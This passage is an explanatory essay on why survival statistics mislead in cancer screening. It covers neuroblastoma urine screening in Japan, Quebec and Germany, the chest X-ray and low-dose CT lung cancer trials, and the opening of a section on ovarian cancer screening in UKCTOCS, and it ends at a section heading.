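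In the lead-time example, patients in both groups die at 70, so mortality is the same. In the overdiagnosis example, with 100,000 people in each group, 6 in every 1,000 die of the cancer in both groups, however many harmless cases screening adds. Length bias also disappears, because randomisation gives both groups about the same mix of fast and slow tumours, and every death counts whether or not screening found the tumour. Wegwarth and colleagues cite a US National Cancer Institute committee that called lower mortality in a randomised trial the only reliable proof that screening saves lives.

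### Deaths from the disease or from any cause?

Some critics of screening want trials to show a reduction in deaths from all causes. Counting deaths from one cancer requires deciding what each person died of, and mistakes can bias the result in either direction. A doctor who knows that a patient had prostate cancer may blame it for a death from something else, which makes screening look worse because screened men have more diagnoses. A doctor may also record a death from surgical complications, or from heart damage caused by radiotherapy, as unrelated to cancer, which makes screening look better than it is. Counting all deaths avoids both errors and is closer to measuring what people want from screening, which is to live longer.

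The objection to counting deaths from every cause is that hardly any trial could be large enough. In the Swedish Two-County trial, the benefit was about one fewer breast cancer death per 1,000 women. To have an 80% chance of detecting such a benefit, a trial needs about 39,000 women in each group if it counts only breast cancer deaths, but about 1.3 million if it counts deaths from every cause.

Critics can answer that one extra death per 1,000 women from the harms of treatment would cancel a benefit this small, and that a trial of ordinary size would be too small to detect that harm. This is a good reason to be careful with the phrase "saves lives", but it does not make total mortality a better main outcome, since that measure would miss both the harm and the benefit. Researchers can look for the most likely harms directly, by counting deaths that follow biopsies, surgery and other treatment.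 They can also have a committee judge causes of death without knowing who was offered screening. Disease-specific mortality is the better main measure if it includes deaths caused by screening and treatment, with total mortality as a check for large, unexpected harms.

### Do survival statistics mislead in practice?

*Are increasing 5-year survival rates evidence of success against cancer?* (Welch et al., 2000) compared changes in survival and mortality for 20 types of tumour in the United States. Five-year survival improved for all 20, but mortality fell for only 12 and rose for the other eight. The correlation between the change in survival and the change in mortality was zero. If survival gains reflected lives saved, the cancers with the largest gains should have had the largest falls in mortality. Survival tended to rise most for the cancers whose diagnoses rose most, as earlier diagnosis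 and overdiagnosis would produce.

Other researchers objected that deaths can rise because a cancer becomes more common. In a re-examination with the same title, Lichtenberg controlled for changes in incidence, using US and Australian data, and found a highly significant correlation between survival and mortality. Maruvka, Tang and Michor (2014), in *On the Validity of Using Increases in 5-Year Survival Rates*, give the example of non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system. Between 1975 and 2000, US deaths from it rose from 5.6 to 7.9 per 100,000, while new cases rose from 11 to 20. If the ratio of deaths to new cases had stayed the same, the death rate would have reached 10.2. Across cancers, they found that survival tended to improve more where this ratio fell more, with a correlation of −0.55 in the US data.

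That correlation is weaker evidence than it appears. Deaths divided by new cases is nearly another measure of survival, so we would expect the two to move together, and overdiagnosis improves both. For thyroid cancer in Korea, the ratio fell from about 6% to 0.6% while the death rate hardly changed. Maruvka and colleagues acknowledge the problem and repeated the analysis using only cancers whose incidence had not risen. The correlation mostly held, which is reasonable evidence that care improved for those cancers. They then infer that survival gains are probably real for the other cancers too, but this does not follow, because overdiagnosis is most likely in cancers with rising incidence.

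Health officials continue to use both measures. *Cancer Statistics in Korea* cites higher survival and a low ratio of deaths to cases as evidence that the country's cancer programme works, much as survival figures from Kyoto once supported screening infants for neuroblastoma. The Korean programme may well have prevented deaths from stomach cancer, which fell from 23.9 to 5.7 per 100,000 between 1999 and 2022. But fewer people were also getting the disease, and neither survival nor the ratio can show how much of the fall in deaths was due to screening.

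Doctors often mistake longer survival for evidence that screening prevents deaths. Wegwarth and colleagues asked 412 US primary care physicians about two hypothetical screening tests. One raised five-year survival from 68% to 99%, and the other reduced cancer deaths from 2 to 1.6 per 1,000 people. The researchers had based both on prostate cancer data but didn't tell the physicians. Sixty-nine percent of the physicians would definitely recommend the first test, and only 23% the second.

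A doctor could reasonably hesitate over a benefit of 0.4 fewer deaths per 1,000 people, so those answers alone do not prove a misunderstanding. The physicians' other answers are stronger evidence of one. Nearly half of those who thought the first test saved lives estimated that it would prevent 300 to 310 deaths per 1,000 people screened, apparently by subtracting 68% from 99%. When the researchers asked what proves that screening saves lives, 81% accepted lower mortality in a randomised trial, but 76% also accepted better survival and 47% accepted the discovery of more cancers.

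More information often made the physicians keener on the tests. When they learned that the second test also raised the number of diagnoses from 27 to 46 per 1,000, 62% became more likely to recommend it, although this meant about 47 extra diagnoses for each death prevented. Learning that the first test found a larger share of cancers at an early stage had a similar effect on their view of it. The researchers then gave them a note explaining that neither better survival nor more early-stage cancers proves that screening saves lives. After reading it, 21% said they were less likely to recommend the first test and 29% more likely.

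## Why did urine screening of infants not reduce deaths from neuroblastoma?

Neuroblastoma is a cancer of immature nerve tissue that often starts in the adrenal gland, above the kidney. It is the most common solid tumour of childhood outside the brain, but only about one child in 7,000 develops it. About 40% of cases are diagnosed in the first year of life and more than 90% before the age of six (Woods, 2021, *Screening for Neuroblastoma Using Urinary Catecholamines*).

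Some neuroblastomas spread to the bones and kill the child despite intensive treatment, while others shrink and vanish without treatment, which doctors call spontaneous regression. Age at diagnosis is a rough guide to the outlook. Doctors cure about 90% of children diagnosed before 18 months, while Testing Treatments' *Lessons from neuroblastoma screening* gives a five-year survival rate of about 55% for those diagnosed between the ages of one and four.

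Most neuroblastomas produce hormones related to adrenaline. The body breaks these down into vanillylmandelic acid and homovanillic acid, which pass into the urine. About 90% of patients who come to a doctor with symptoms have raised levels of these acids, which a laboratory can measure cheaply in urine from a wet nappy. A urine test at six months would find the advanced tumours of three-year-olds in time if they had been small and curable in infancy, but nobody knew whether they had been.

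### From Kyoto to the whole of Japan

Kyoto began testing infants in 1973. Katanoda (2016), in *Neuroblastoma Mass Screening*, reports that survival among neuroblastoma patients rose from 17.1% to 72.2% after the city introduced screening. In *Mass screening for neuroblastoma in infants in Japan*, an interim report from eight districts, Sawada, Nakata and colleagues (1984) described 16 tumours among 281,939 infants. Fifteen of the children were alive, and the other had died a month after surgery. Japan extended screening to the whole country in the mid-1980s, and by 2001 about 90% of infants took part. Of the 337 infants diagnosed in the first three years of the national programme, 97% were alive in 1990.

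These are all survival figures, so lead time, length bias and overdiagnosis could have produced them. Overdiagnosis alone could account for much of the rise in survival in Kyoto. The US National Cancer Institute's evidence summary, *Neuroblastoma Screening (PDQ®)*, reports that diagnoses in Japan rose from 11.56 per 100,000 births before screening to 29.80 among children born in 1990–1998. If every extra patient survived and no other patient did better, an increase of that size would raise survival from 17.1% to about 68%. Kyoto's early test was less sensitive than the one used in the 1990s and probably found fewer harmless tumours, so better treatment may explain part of the rise.

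Kyoto was too small to show whether deaths had fallen. Katanoda points out that fewer than 100 children a year died of neuroblastoma in all of Japan. A specialist in Australia reanalysed the Japanese results, measuring survival from each child's date of birth instead of the date of diagnosis. The screened children no longer had a survival advantage, and New South Wales dropped its plans for screening.

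### The Quebec and German studies

Researchers in Quebec offered the test to every child born in the province between 1989 and 1994, at three weeks and again at six months. They compared these children with 2.4 million born over the same period in parts of Canada and the United States that had no screening. The study was not randomised. The province thought it needed heavy advertising to persuade parents, and Woods explains that a randomised trial would have had too much overlap in who was screened.

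Six German states offered the test between 1995 and 2000, and the other ten served as the comparison. The researchers tested children at about one year of age because they suspected that the Japanese and Quebec programmes were screening too early to catch the dangerous tumours.

| | Quebec | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Children offered the test | 476,603 | 2,581,188 |
| Share tested | 91% at three weeks, 74% at six months | 61% |
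| Tumours found by screening | 43 | 149 |
| Tumours diagnosed after a normal result | 52 | 55 |
| Positive predictive value | 52% | 8.4% |
| Deaths from neuroblastoma per 100,000 children, screened area | 4.8 | 3.5 |
| Deaths from neuroblastoma per 100,000 children, comparison areas | 3.3 to 5.3 | 3.8 |

Quebec's death rate up to the age of nine was within the range of rates in the comparison areas. In Germany, the small difference in deaths could easily have been due to chance. *Neuroblastoma Screening at 1 Year of Age* (Berthold, Spix and colleagues, 2021), which reports the final German results, also found no change in mortality compared with children born before or after the programme.

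Screening increased the number of diagnoses. Woods, Tuchman and colleagues, in *Screening for neuroblastoma is ineffective in reducing the incidence of unfavourable advanced*, counted 118 cases in Quebec, compared with the 54.5 expected from rates in the comparison areas. The test does not account for the whole excess, because 75 of the 118 children were diagnosed without it. Publicity may have made parents and doctors more alert. After the screening stopped, diagnoses took three years to fall, which Woods calls a halo effect. In Germany, the screened states had 13.4 cases between the ages of one and six per 100,000 births, and the other states had 9.3.

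Neither study found that screening reduced later cases of advanced disease, as it should have if it caught dangerous tumours early. Advanced tumours in older Quebec children were 1.52 times as common as expected (95% confidence interval 0.95 to 2.23). In Germany, Schilling, Spix and colleagues (2002) reported in *Neuroblastoma screening at one year of age* that stage 4 disease, which has spread to distant parts of the body, occurred in 3.7 per 100,000 screened children and 3.8 per 100,000 children in the comparison states.

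These results cannot rule out a small benefit. *Is neuroblastoma screening evaluation needed and feasible?* (Estève, Parker and colleagues, 1995) estimated that even two screens, at 12 and 18 months, would reduce deaths by little more than 25%. It calculated that a trial would have to recruit half a million children a year for five to seven years, and follow as many again for comparison, to detect this reduction. The Quebec cohort had fewer than half a million children in total, and the confidence interval for its death rate relative to Ontario's ran from 36% lower to 92% higher.

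The German study was larger, but only 61% of the children took the test. A 25% reduction in deaths among those tested would have lowered deaths in the screened states by about 15%. The reported rates imply roughly 90 deaths in the screened states and 80 in the others, so the confidence interval runs roughly from a third fewer deaths with screening to a quarter more. A 15% reduction is well inside that range.

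### Which tumours the test found

Most of the tumours that screening found were not the ones that killed children. Three of the 149 German children diagnosed by screening had died by the time of the first report (2%), compared with 14 of the 55 diagnosed after a normal result (25%). Some of this gap could be due to lead time, but the tumours also differed biologically. Those found by screening almost always had features that predict a good outcome. The missed ones were much more likely to have extra copies of *MYCN*, a gene that drives aggressive growth.

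Woods gives three possible reasons why screening failed against the aggressive tumours. Some do not release enough of the two substances to raise the level in urine, some grow too fast for a test at a fixed age to catch, and some resist treatment even when they are small. The test was therefore less accurate in practice than expected from the figure of 90%. In Quebec, it found 43 of the 95 tumours detected in screened children, a sensitivity of 45%, and doctors found the other 52 later. The test did not help the children with those 52 tumours, even if some may not have been detectable at six months.

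A more sensitive test would still have found harmless tumours. Schilling and colleagues estimated that 7 in every 100,000 screened children were overdiagnosed, which is about 100 of the 149 children whose cancer the German programme found (confidence interval about 70 to 135). There could be so many because, without screening, these tumours would have regressed spontaneously before anyone knew of them. *Molecular Basis and Clinical Features of Neuroblastoma* treats the screening studies as the strongest evidence that such regression happens.

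Surgeons removed tumours that would have gone away without treatment, and some infants also had chemotherapy. The National Cancer Institute lists deaths from complications of treatment among the harms of screening. False positives also led to long periods of repeated tests before doctors could tell parents that their child did not have cancer. Germany had about 11 false positives for every tumour found. Woods cites an estimate that 9,200 children in the United States and Canada avoided unnecessary treatment between 1989 and 2002 because the two countries waited for the Quebec results instead of introducing screening.

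### The Japanese evidence for a benefit

Several Japanese studies reached the opposite conclusion. A government-funded study found that deaths from neuroblastoma were 72% lower among children who had taken part in screening than among those who had not. Eiso Hiyama and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in 2008 that deaths fell from 5.38 per 100,000 births before screening to 3.90 in the late 1980s and 2.83 in 1990–1998, after laboratories had switched to a more accurate method.

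Hiroshima University's *神経芽腫の遺伝子異常からスクリーニングの有効性を実証* (2008), a press release on the work of Hiyama's group, compares death rates from neuroblastoma diagnosed after six months of age. In the 1990s, the rate was 2.19 per 100,000 among screening participants and 4.79 among non-participants. The rate before screening had been 5.01, close to that of the non-participants, so the group concluded that treatment had hardly improved and that screening had caused the fall.

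This conclusion depends on non-participants being much like other children, but they made up only about 10% of children in the government-funded study and 14% in Hiyama's. Parents who miss a free test may also be slower to take a sick child to a doctor. If their children were always at higher risk of dying, better treatment could have brought their death rate down to the old national average, making it look as if nothing had changed. The government-funded study was meant to compare deaths from all causes to check for such differences, since a urine test for one rare cancer could not explain a large gap in other deaths. According to Katanoda, the health ministry refused the researchers access to the death certificates.

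Hisashige (2014), in *Effectiveness of Nationwide Screening Program for Neuroblastoma in Japan*, followed 4.31 million children and found that the death rate was 45% lower among participants (confidence interval 2% to 69%). Advanced disease between the ages of one and four was 60% less common among them. But the mortality result is based on few deaths, 49 among participants and 17 among non-participants. Non-participants would have had about 10 deaths if the two groups had died at the same rate. For about a third of the 66 deaths, the researchers learned whether the child had taken part by interviewing the parents.

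Hisashige also argues that the Quebec study used an inferior laboratory method for its first test. This objection is fair, but it does not apply to the German study, which used the more accurate method. If screening had cut deaths among participants in the German study by 72%, deaths across the screened states would have fallen by about 44%, which the results rule out. If it had halved deaths among participants, deaths across those states would have fallen by about 30%, which is barely compatible with the results.

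Both foreign studies compared whole areas, including families who declined the test, so differences between participants and non-participants could not bias the results in the same way. Areas can also differ, and death rates did vary among Quebec's comparison areas. This is less of a problem in Germany, where rates before and after the programme were also similar. Even if Hiyama's figures are correct and screening caused the whole fall in deaths, it produced about seven extra diagnoses for each death prevented.

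### After Japan stopped

The Quebec and German researchers published their mortality results in 2002. Japan's health ministry set up a committee in May 2003. Three months later the committee recommended halting screening, though it had not explained why the Japanese and foreign studies disagreed. Most municipalities stopped within the following year.

The end of national screening provided another test of the Japanese claims that screening reduced deaths. If screening had caused the difference between participants and non-participants in Hiyama's study, stopping it should have raised the death rate from about 2.6 to 4.8 per 100,000 births. Katanoda, Hayashi and colleagues (2009) found no significant increase. They used deaths from cancer of the adrenal gland, nearly all of which are due to neuroblastoma, and counted 118 among children under 15 in 2001–2003 and 123 in 2004–2006. Among children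 aged one to four, the death rate had been falling by about 4% a year since 1980, and the trend did not change significantly when national screening began or ended. Two or three years was too short to be sure, but the National Cancer Institute describes a later study, covering 1993 to 2014, in which mortality at each age stayed much the same.

Better treatment could have hidden an increase in deaths. *Effects of the Cessation of Mass Screening for Neuroblastoma at 6 Months* (Ioka, Inoue and colleagues, 2016) found that five-year survival among patients aged 2 to 14 in Osaka rose from 52% in 1985–2003 to 77% in 2004–2007. But better treatment would not have prevented an increase in diagnoses among older children. The study that ran to 2014 found no such increase in five prefectures, while diagnoses in infants fell sharply.

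Yoneda, Tajiri and colleagues (2016) reported in *Incidence of stage IV neuroblastoma patients 2-5 years of age was increased* that stage 4 disease at ages two to five rose from 5.24 to 18.31 after screening stopped. Their abstract gives these as rates per 100,000 births, but they match the number of patients only if they are per million. The two figures also come from different registries, and the registry used for the earlier figure seems to have missed many older children. It recorded 8 cases of any stage per million births at ages two to five in the 1990s, while Osaka's cancer registry recorded about 49 per million at ages two to four among children born in 1988–2003. The apparent increase is therefore weak evidence that stopping screening did harm.

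Part of Osaka prefecture tried screening at 18 months instead, hoping to find more of the dangerous tumours. Yamamichi, Yoneda and colleagues (2021) reviewed the programme in *Results of mass screening for neuroblastoma in 18-month-old infants in Osaka area*. Between 2004 and 2017 it tested 142,423 children, of whom 85 had positive results and 14 had neuroblastoma. Doctors classed 12 of the tumours as very low risk and two as high risk, which is one high-risk tumour for about every 71,000 children tested. Yamamichi and colleagues concluded that the test was an inefficient way to find dangerous disease. Because there was no comparison group, we also can't tell whether earlier diagnosis helped the two children with high-risk tumours.

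## Why did chest X-ray screening fail where low-dose CT succeeded?

Neuroblastoma screening failed largely because most of the tumours it found were harmless. Lung cancer seemed a better target because it is usually fatal. Only about 15% of patients survive five years after diagnosis, and about 70% already have advanced disease at diagnosis, according to de Koning, van der Aalst and colleagues (2020) in *Reduced Lung-Cancer Mortality with Volume CT Screening*. Surgeons can often remove a small tumour that has not spread, so doctors had good reason to expect earlier detection to save lives.

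In large trials, screening with low-dose computed tomography (CT) reduced deaths from lung cancer, but screening with chest X-rays did not. A chest X-ray is a single flat picture, in which the ribs, heart and blood vessels can hide a small tumour. CT combines X-rays from many angles into cross-sections of the chest, and low-dose CT does this with about a fifth of the radiation of a standard CT scan.

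### The early X-ray trials

*Lung cancer screening: from imaging to biomarker* describes a British trial, published in 1968, in which 29,723 men had a chest X-ray every six months for three years and another 25,311 had one only at the beginning and end. Five-year survival was 23% among patients diagnosed by screening and 6% among patients in the comparison group. But 62 men in the screened group died of lung cancer (2.1 per 1,000) and 59 in the comparison group (2.3 per 1,000), a difference that chance could easily explain.

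The Mayo Lung Project, which ran from 1971 to 1983 at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota, first gave 10,933 male smokers a chest X-ray and a sputum test, which looks for cancer cells in coughed-up mucus. Researchers excluded the 91 men who already had lung cancer and others who were unfit for surgery or unlikely to live five years, and randomised 9,211 men. They offered one group both tests every four months for six years and advised the other to have them once a year, the clinic's standard recommendation. The death counts below come from *Lung Cancer Screening: Current Status in the United States*, and the other figures come from *Lung Cancer Mortality in the Mayo Lung Project* (Marcus, Bergstralh and colleagues, 2000).

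| By July 1983 | Screened every four months | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Men randomised | 4,618 | 4,593 |
| Lung cancers | 206 | 160 |
| Early-stage cancers removed by surgery | 83 | 41 |
| Late-stage or unremoved cancers | 123 | 119 |
| Five-year survival of these patients | 35% | 19% |
| Deaths from lung cancer | 122 | 115 |

Surgeons removed twice as many early tumours in the screened group, and five-year survival nearly doubled. But the screened group also had slightly more late-stage cancers than the control group. It should have had fewer if screening had caught dangerous tumours before they spread.

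The trial was designed to detect a halving of lung cancer deaths, and was so small that it had only a 48% chance of detecting a 20% reduction. Marcus and colleagues therefore followed the men until the end of 1996, a median of 20.5 years. By then, 337 men in the screened group and 303 in the usual-care group had died of lung cancer. The lung cancer death rate was 13% higher in the screened group, with a confidence interval from 5% lower to 30% higher.

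Marcus and colleagues calculated that the longer follow-up raised the chance of detecting a 20% reduction to 88%. That figure is too optimistic, because nearly all the additional deaths came from cancers diagnosed after the trial had ended, when screening could no longer help. The deaths up to 1983 give a rough confidence interval from 18% fewer deaths with screening to 37% more, so a large benefit was unlikely but a modest one was still possible.

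Two other American trials, at Johns Hopkins and Memorial Sloan-Kettering, each followed about 10,000 people and compared X-rays alone with X-rays plus sputum tests. *Progress and prospects of early detection in lung cancer* reports that the sputum tests alone detected about 20% of the cancers in the groups that had both, almost all at an early stage, but did not reduce deaths. Because everyone had X-rays, these trials could not show whether X-rays helped.

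### Overdiagnosis or chance?

Marcus and colleagues concluded that many of the extra tumours in the Mayo trial were probably overdiagnosed. Strauss and colleagues, who thought the trial had missed a real benefit, objected that overdiagnosis contradicted almost everything known about lung cancer. Marcus and colleagues replied that this knowledge came mostly from patients whose tumours were dangerous enough to cause symptoms. They also disagreed about an autopsy study that found 26 unsuspected lung cancers in 2,886 people. Strauss and colleagues noted that 15 of the cancers had spread and inferred that most of these people had died of them. Marcus and colleagues noted that the other 11 were at stage 0 or stage I, the earliest stages. Unsuspected lung cancers could well include both deadly and harmless ones.

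The alternative explanation was that, by chance, more men in the screened group were going to develop lung cancer. Oncology NEWS International's *Reanalysis Suggests Mortality Advantage for Lung Cancer Screening* reports an analysis that adjusted deaths for the number of cancers and concluded that X-ray screening worked. If chance alone gave the screened group 29% more cancers than the other group, it would have had about 53 early cancers and 153 late ones without screening. It actually had 83 and 123, so screening would have caught 30 cancers early that doctors would otherwise have found late.

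This account is consistent, but a difference in cancers this large would arise by chance in only about one in 60 trials. It also requires the benefit of screening to have cancelled the extra risk almost exactly, for both late-stage cancers and deaths. The two groups were similar in age, smoking and deaths from other causes, which gives no sign that their underlying risk differed.

If screening had only brought diagnoses forward, the usual-care group would eventually have had as many cancers as the screened group. But further follow-up by Marcus and colleagues (*Journal of the National Cancer Institute*, 2006) found 585 cancers in the screened group and 500 in the usual-care group. This lasting excess supports overdiagnosis. However, the gap had grown from 46 to 85, and screening that ended by 1983 could hardly have caused the growth. Edward Patz, a radiologist who wrote the accompanying editorial,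 called the reason for the growth uncertain. Chance could easily explain the increase of 39, and may also explain some of the original 46.

### The PLCO trial

The much larger Prostate, Lung, Colorectal and Ovarian (PLCO) Cancer Screening Trial tested whether the Mayo researchers had missed a modest benefit. It randomised 154,901 Americans aged 55 to 74, whether or not they smoked. Half were offered annual chest X-rays for four years, and the rest had their usual care.

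*Screening by chest radiograph and lung cancer mortality* (Oken, Hocking and colleagues, 2011) reported 1,213 deaths from lung cancer in the X-ray group and 1,230 in the usual-care group after up to 13 years. The ratio of the death rates was 0.99 (confidence interval 0.87 to 1.22). At least 79% of the X-ray group took part in each round and only 11% of the usual-care group were screened elsewhere, so poor attendance cannot explain the result.

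The stages at diagnosis were similar in the two groups, so annual X-rays did not produce even the apparent improvement seen in the Mayo trial. The X-ray group had only 5% more diagnoses, which could have been due to chance. Among the heavy smokers, deaths over six years were 6% lower with X-rays (confidence interval 19% lower to 10% higher). X-rays may help this group a little, but the trial provides no good evidence that they do.

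### The National Lung Screening Trial

The US National Cancer Institute had meanwhile begun a trial of CT. The trial, reported in *Reduced Lung-Cancer Mortality with Low-Dose Computed Tomographic Screening* (National Lung Screening Trial Research Team, 2011), enrolled 53,454 people aged 55 to 74 at 33 medical centres. All had smoked for at least 30 pack-years, the equivalent of a pack a day for 30 years, and former smokers had quit within the previous 15 years. Participants had three annual screens, with either low-dose CT or a chest X-ray. The researchers used X-rays for comparison because the PLCO trial was already comparing X-rays with usual care.

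The accuracy figures below follow from the trial's counts, if every cancer diagnosed after a negative screen counts as a miss.

| | Low-dose CT | Chest X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| People randomised | 26,722 | 26,732 |
| Share of screens that were positive | 24.2% | 6.9% |
| Sensitivity | 94% | 67% |
| Specificity | 76% | 93% |
| Positive predictive value | 3.6% | 5.5% |
| Lung cancers diagnosed | 1,060 | 941 |
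| Stage I cancers | 520 | 289 |
| Stage IV cancers | 226 | 335 |
| Deaths from lung cancer | 356 | 443 |

The death rate from lung cancer was 20% lower with CT than with X-ray (confidence interval 6.8% to 26.7%). Among people who had at least one screen, 1.3% of the CT group and 1.6% of the X-ray group died of the disease, so 320 people needed CT screening to prevent one death. The lung cancer deaths included those caused by diagnostic procedures and treatment, and the reviewers who judged each cause of death did not know which test the person had received. *Lung cancer screening with low-dose helical CT* (Kramer, Berg and colleagues, 2011) described the trial as the first large randomised trial to find that screening reduced lung cancer deaths.

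This benefit came with many false alarms. Over three rounds, 39% of the CT group had at least one positive result, and 96.4% of the positive results were false. Another scan usually resolved a false positive, but 164 led to surgery, about two for each death prevented. Six people without lung cancer died within 60 days of an invasive procedure, although the researchers could not tell whether the procedures caused the deaths.

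Deaths from all causes were also 6.7% lower with CT (1,877 compared with 2,000). Few screening trials are large enough to find such a difference, and chance probably explains part of this one. Lung cancer deaths accounted for only 60% of the reduction, and there is no obvious reason why CT screening should have prevented many other deaths. With lung cancer deaths excluded, the reduction was 3.2% and not statistically significant.

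*Lung Cancer Incidence and Mortality with Extended Follow-up* (2019) extended the comparison to a median of 12.3 years. By then there had been 1,147 lung cancer deaths in the CT group and 1,236 in the X-ray group, a difference of 89, compared with 87 in the first report. The relative reduction in lung cancer deaths had shrunk from 20% to 8% because cancers that developed after screening ended had added about the same number of deaths to both groups. CT screening had therefore prevented about 89 deaths or delayed them by many years, which amounts to one death prevented for every 303 people screened.

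### The NELSON trial

The NELSON trial, in the Netherlands and Belgium, compared CT with no screening. It randomised 13,195 men and 2,594 women, most aged 50 to 74, who smoked heavily or had stopped within the past ten years. It offered the screened group four scans over five and a half years. De Koning and colleagues reported that after ten years, 156 men in the screened group and 206 in the control group had died of lung cancer, a reduction of 24% (confidence interval 6% to 39%). Screening prevented one death for about every 134 men offered it. The reduction among women was 33%, but the trial included too few women for a reliable estimate.

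NELSON also had far fewer false positives. In the American trial, any solid-looking spot at least 4 mm across could count as positive. The NELSON researchers measured each spot's volume and, if the result was unclear, scanned the person again to see how fast the spot was growing. Only 2.1% of scans were positive in the end, and 43.5% of those positives were cancer. Part of the improvement is due to the trials defining a positive differently, because 9.2% of NELSON screens led to another scan, and the American trial would have counted many of these as positive. Even so, far fewer people saw a lung specialist.

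Total mortality did not fall in NELSON. In the screened group 868 men died, compared with 860 in the control group, because more of the screened men died of causes other than lung cancer. That excess could be due to chance. De Koning and colleagues had expected screening to lower total mortality by only about 2.5%, far too little for a trial of this size to detect.

### Why CT worked

X-rays and CT both found extra early cancers, but only CT clearly reduced the number of advanced ones. In the Mayo trial, X-ray screening found 42 additional early cancers, but late-stage disease did not fall. In the National Lung Screening Trial, the CT group had 231 more stage I cancers than the X-ray group and 109 fewer at stage IV. Many of the tumours that CT found early must therefore have been dangerous.

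Low-dose CT succeeded because it showed smaller tumours, and effective treatment was available for cancers at that early stage. In the CT group, 92.5% of stage I patients had surgery. Advances in treatment since the 1970s cannot explain why CT did better than X-ray, because the X-ray group was treated at the same hospitals in the same years.

The more useful test could not have been predicted from the accuracy figures. CT had lower specificity and positive predictive value, so a health service that wanted the fewest false alarms would have chosen X-rays. CT's higher sensitivity mattered more than its extra false alarms because it found more cancers that surgeons could still cure.

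CT screening reduced lung cancer deaths by only about a fifth compared with X-ray screening. Neither test usually found small-cell lung cancer, an aggressive type, at an early stage. In the extended follow-up, the CT group had 129 fewer stage IV cancers than the X-ray group but only 89 fewer lung cancer deaths, partly because some tumours spread despite earlier treatment.

Chest X-ray screening failed even among the Mayo men, who all smoked, so a lack of high-risk participants does not explain its failure. Restricting screening to people at high risk still greatly improves the balance of benefit and harm. Lung cancer was about three times as common in the National Lung Screening Trial as in the PLCO trial's usual-care group. If CT reduced deaths by the same 20% in a population like PLCO's, about 950 people would need to be screened to prevent one death, and false positives would probably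 not fall nearly as much as the benefit.

### How much overdiagnosis does CT cause?

When the Mayo follow-up appeared, Marcus warned in a National Cancer Institute statement, *Mayo Lung Project* (2000), that CT would probably find even more harmless tumours than X-rays. The first results of the National Lung Screening Trial seemed to support this, as the CT group had 119 more cancers than the X-ray group, equal to 18% of the cancers found by CT screening. But lead time inflates early estimates of overdiagnosis, and after a median of 11.3 years the excess was only 20 cancers, or 3%.

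The remaining excess was all bronchioloalveolar carcinoma, a usually slow-growing tumour that pathologists have since reclassified. The researchers estimated that 79% of the bronchioloalveolar carcinomas found by CT were overdiagnosed, so Marcus's warning was right about this type.

The overall figure of 3% is uncertain. Its rough confidence interval runs from no overdiagnosis to about 21%, and the X-rays given to the comparison group may also have caused some overdiagnosis. NELSON's comparison group did not have X-ray screening. Its estimate fell from 19.7% after ten years to 8.9% after eleven, and de Koning and colleagues regard the lower figure as an upper limit because some lead times are longer than the follow-up. But the confidence interval around that lower figure extends to 32%. Two smaller trials with similar follow-up gave estimates of 67% in Denmark and zero in Italy.

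A systematic review, *Screening for lung cancer*, estimates about 222 excess cases per 100,000 people screened, compared with no screening. The National Lung Screening Trial found about 330 fewer deaths per 100,000. Together these figures suggest about two overdiagnosed patients for every three deaths prevented. In the Japanese study most favourable to neuroblastoma screening, there were about seven overdiagnosed patients for each death prevented.

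### Screening programmes

Several countries now offer CT screening. Croatia's programme was the first national one in the European Union (*Design of the first national lung cancer screening program*). Australia has a national programme for people at high risk (Australian Government Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, *National Lung Cancer Screening Program*, 2026). In England, people aged 55 to 74 who have ever smoked may be offered a lung health check (Thames Valley Cancer Alliance, *Lung cancer screening programme*). Lung Cancer Europe's *SOLACE+* describes a project to help 19 European countries set up screening.

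Ireland is still piloting CT screening for lung cancer. The Irish Times' *Mobile scanning unit trial has detected almost 40 asymptomatic lung cancers* (2026) reports the number of cancers found, and the head of the Irish Cancer Society cites higher survival rates in support of screening. The Mayo researchers could have reported both for chest X-rays, so the case for the Irish scans rests on the deaths prevented in the two large CT trials.

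Routine screening may do less good than screening did in the trials. The American participants were younger and better educated than other eligible smokers, many of the hospitals had special expertise, and the CT group completed 95% of its planned screens. Only about 4% of eligible Americans were screened in the early years of insurance coverage. Stempniak, in *Nearly 25% of eligible Americans now screened for lung cancer*, cites American Lung Association figures showing that this share rose from 18.2% in 2022 to nearly 25%. *Inequities in access to lung cancer screening among vulnerable populations* (2026) reviewed nine studies and found that poorer people in Europe were generally less likely to take part.

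## Why did earlier detection of ovarian cancer not save lives in the UKCTOCS trial?

CT screening prevented deaths from lung cancer because it found tumours that surgeons could still cure. Finding ovarian cancer early seemed to offer the same opportunity. Five-year survival is more than 90% for women diagnosed at stage I, when the cancer is confined to the ovaries and fallopian tubes. It falls to 27% at stage III, when the cancer has spread within the abdomen, and to 13% at stage IV, when it has reached more distant organs. At diagnosis, 58% of patients already have stage III or IV disease.

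The UK Collaborative Trial of Ovarian Cancer Screening (UKCTOCS) compared two screening methods with no screening. One of them, multimodal screening, increased the number of cancers found at stage I and reduced the number found at stage IV, but it did not clearly reduce deaths. Unlike neuroblastoma screening, it hardly raised the total number of diagnoses, so overdiagnosis was not the main problem.

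### How multimodal screening worked

Multimodal screening began with a blood test for CA-125, a protein that many ovarian tumours release. Doctors have usually treated a level above 35 units per millilitre as abnormal. But many harmless conditions also raise CA-125, and only about half of patients with early-stage cancer have a high level, according to *Recommendations and Choices for BRCA Mutation Carriers at Risk for Ovarian Cancer*.

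The UKCTOCS researchers therefore looked at how each woman's CA-125 level changed from year to year. In women who develop ovarian cancer, the level typically stays near a personal baseline and then starts to rise. The Risk of Ovarian Cancer Algorithm (ROCA) compares a woman's results over time with those of women with and without the disease, and estimates the probability that she has it. A rise can be a warning even if her latest result is below 35.

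From 2005, women with an estimated risk below 1 in 3,500 had their next test a year later. Those with a risk between 1 in 3,500 and 1 in 1,000 had another blood test after 12 weeks. Women at higher risk had a blood test and a transvaginal ultrasound (a scan of the ovaries with a probe in the vagina) after six weeks. Doctors assessed women whose scans were abnormal, and the trial recommended surgery for anyone with a risk above 1 in 5, whatever the scan showed. Doctors also used surgery to confirm the diagnosis, because taking a needle sample from an ovarian tumour can spill cancer cells into the abdomen.

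Menon, Ryan and colleagues (2015), in *Risk Algorithm Using Serial Biomarker Measurements Doubles the Number of Screen-Detected Cancers*, compared the algorithm with fixed cutoffs. The algorithm flagged 135 of 155 invasive cancers (87%), while a cutoff of 35 would have flagged 64 (41%). But the algorithm also flagged many more healthy women than that cutoff would have. A cutoff of about 21 would have matched the algorithm's specificity and found 68% of the cancers, so at equal specificity the algorithm found more cancers but not twice as many.

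### The trial and the accuracy of its tests
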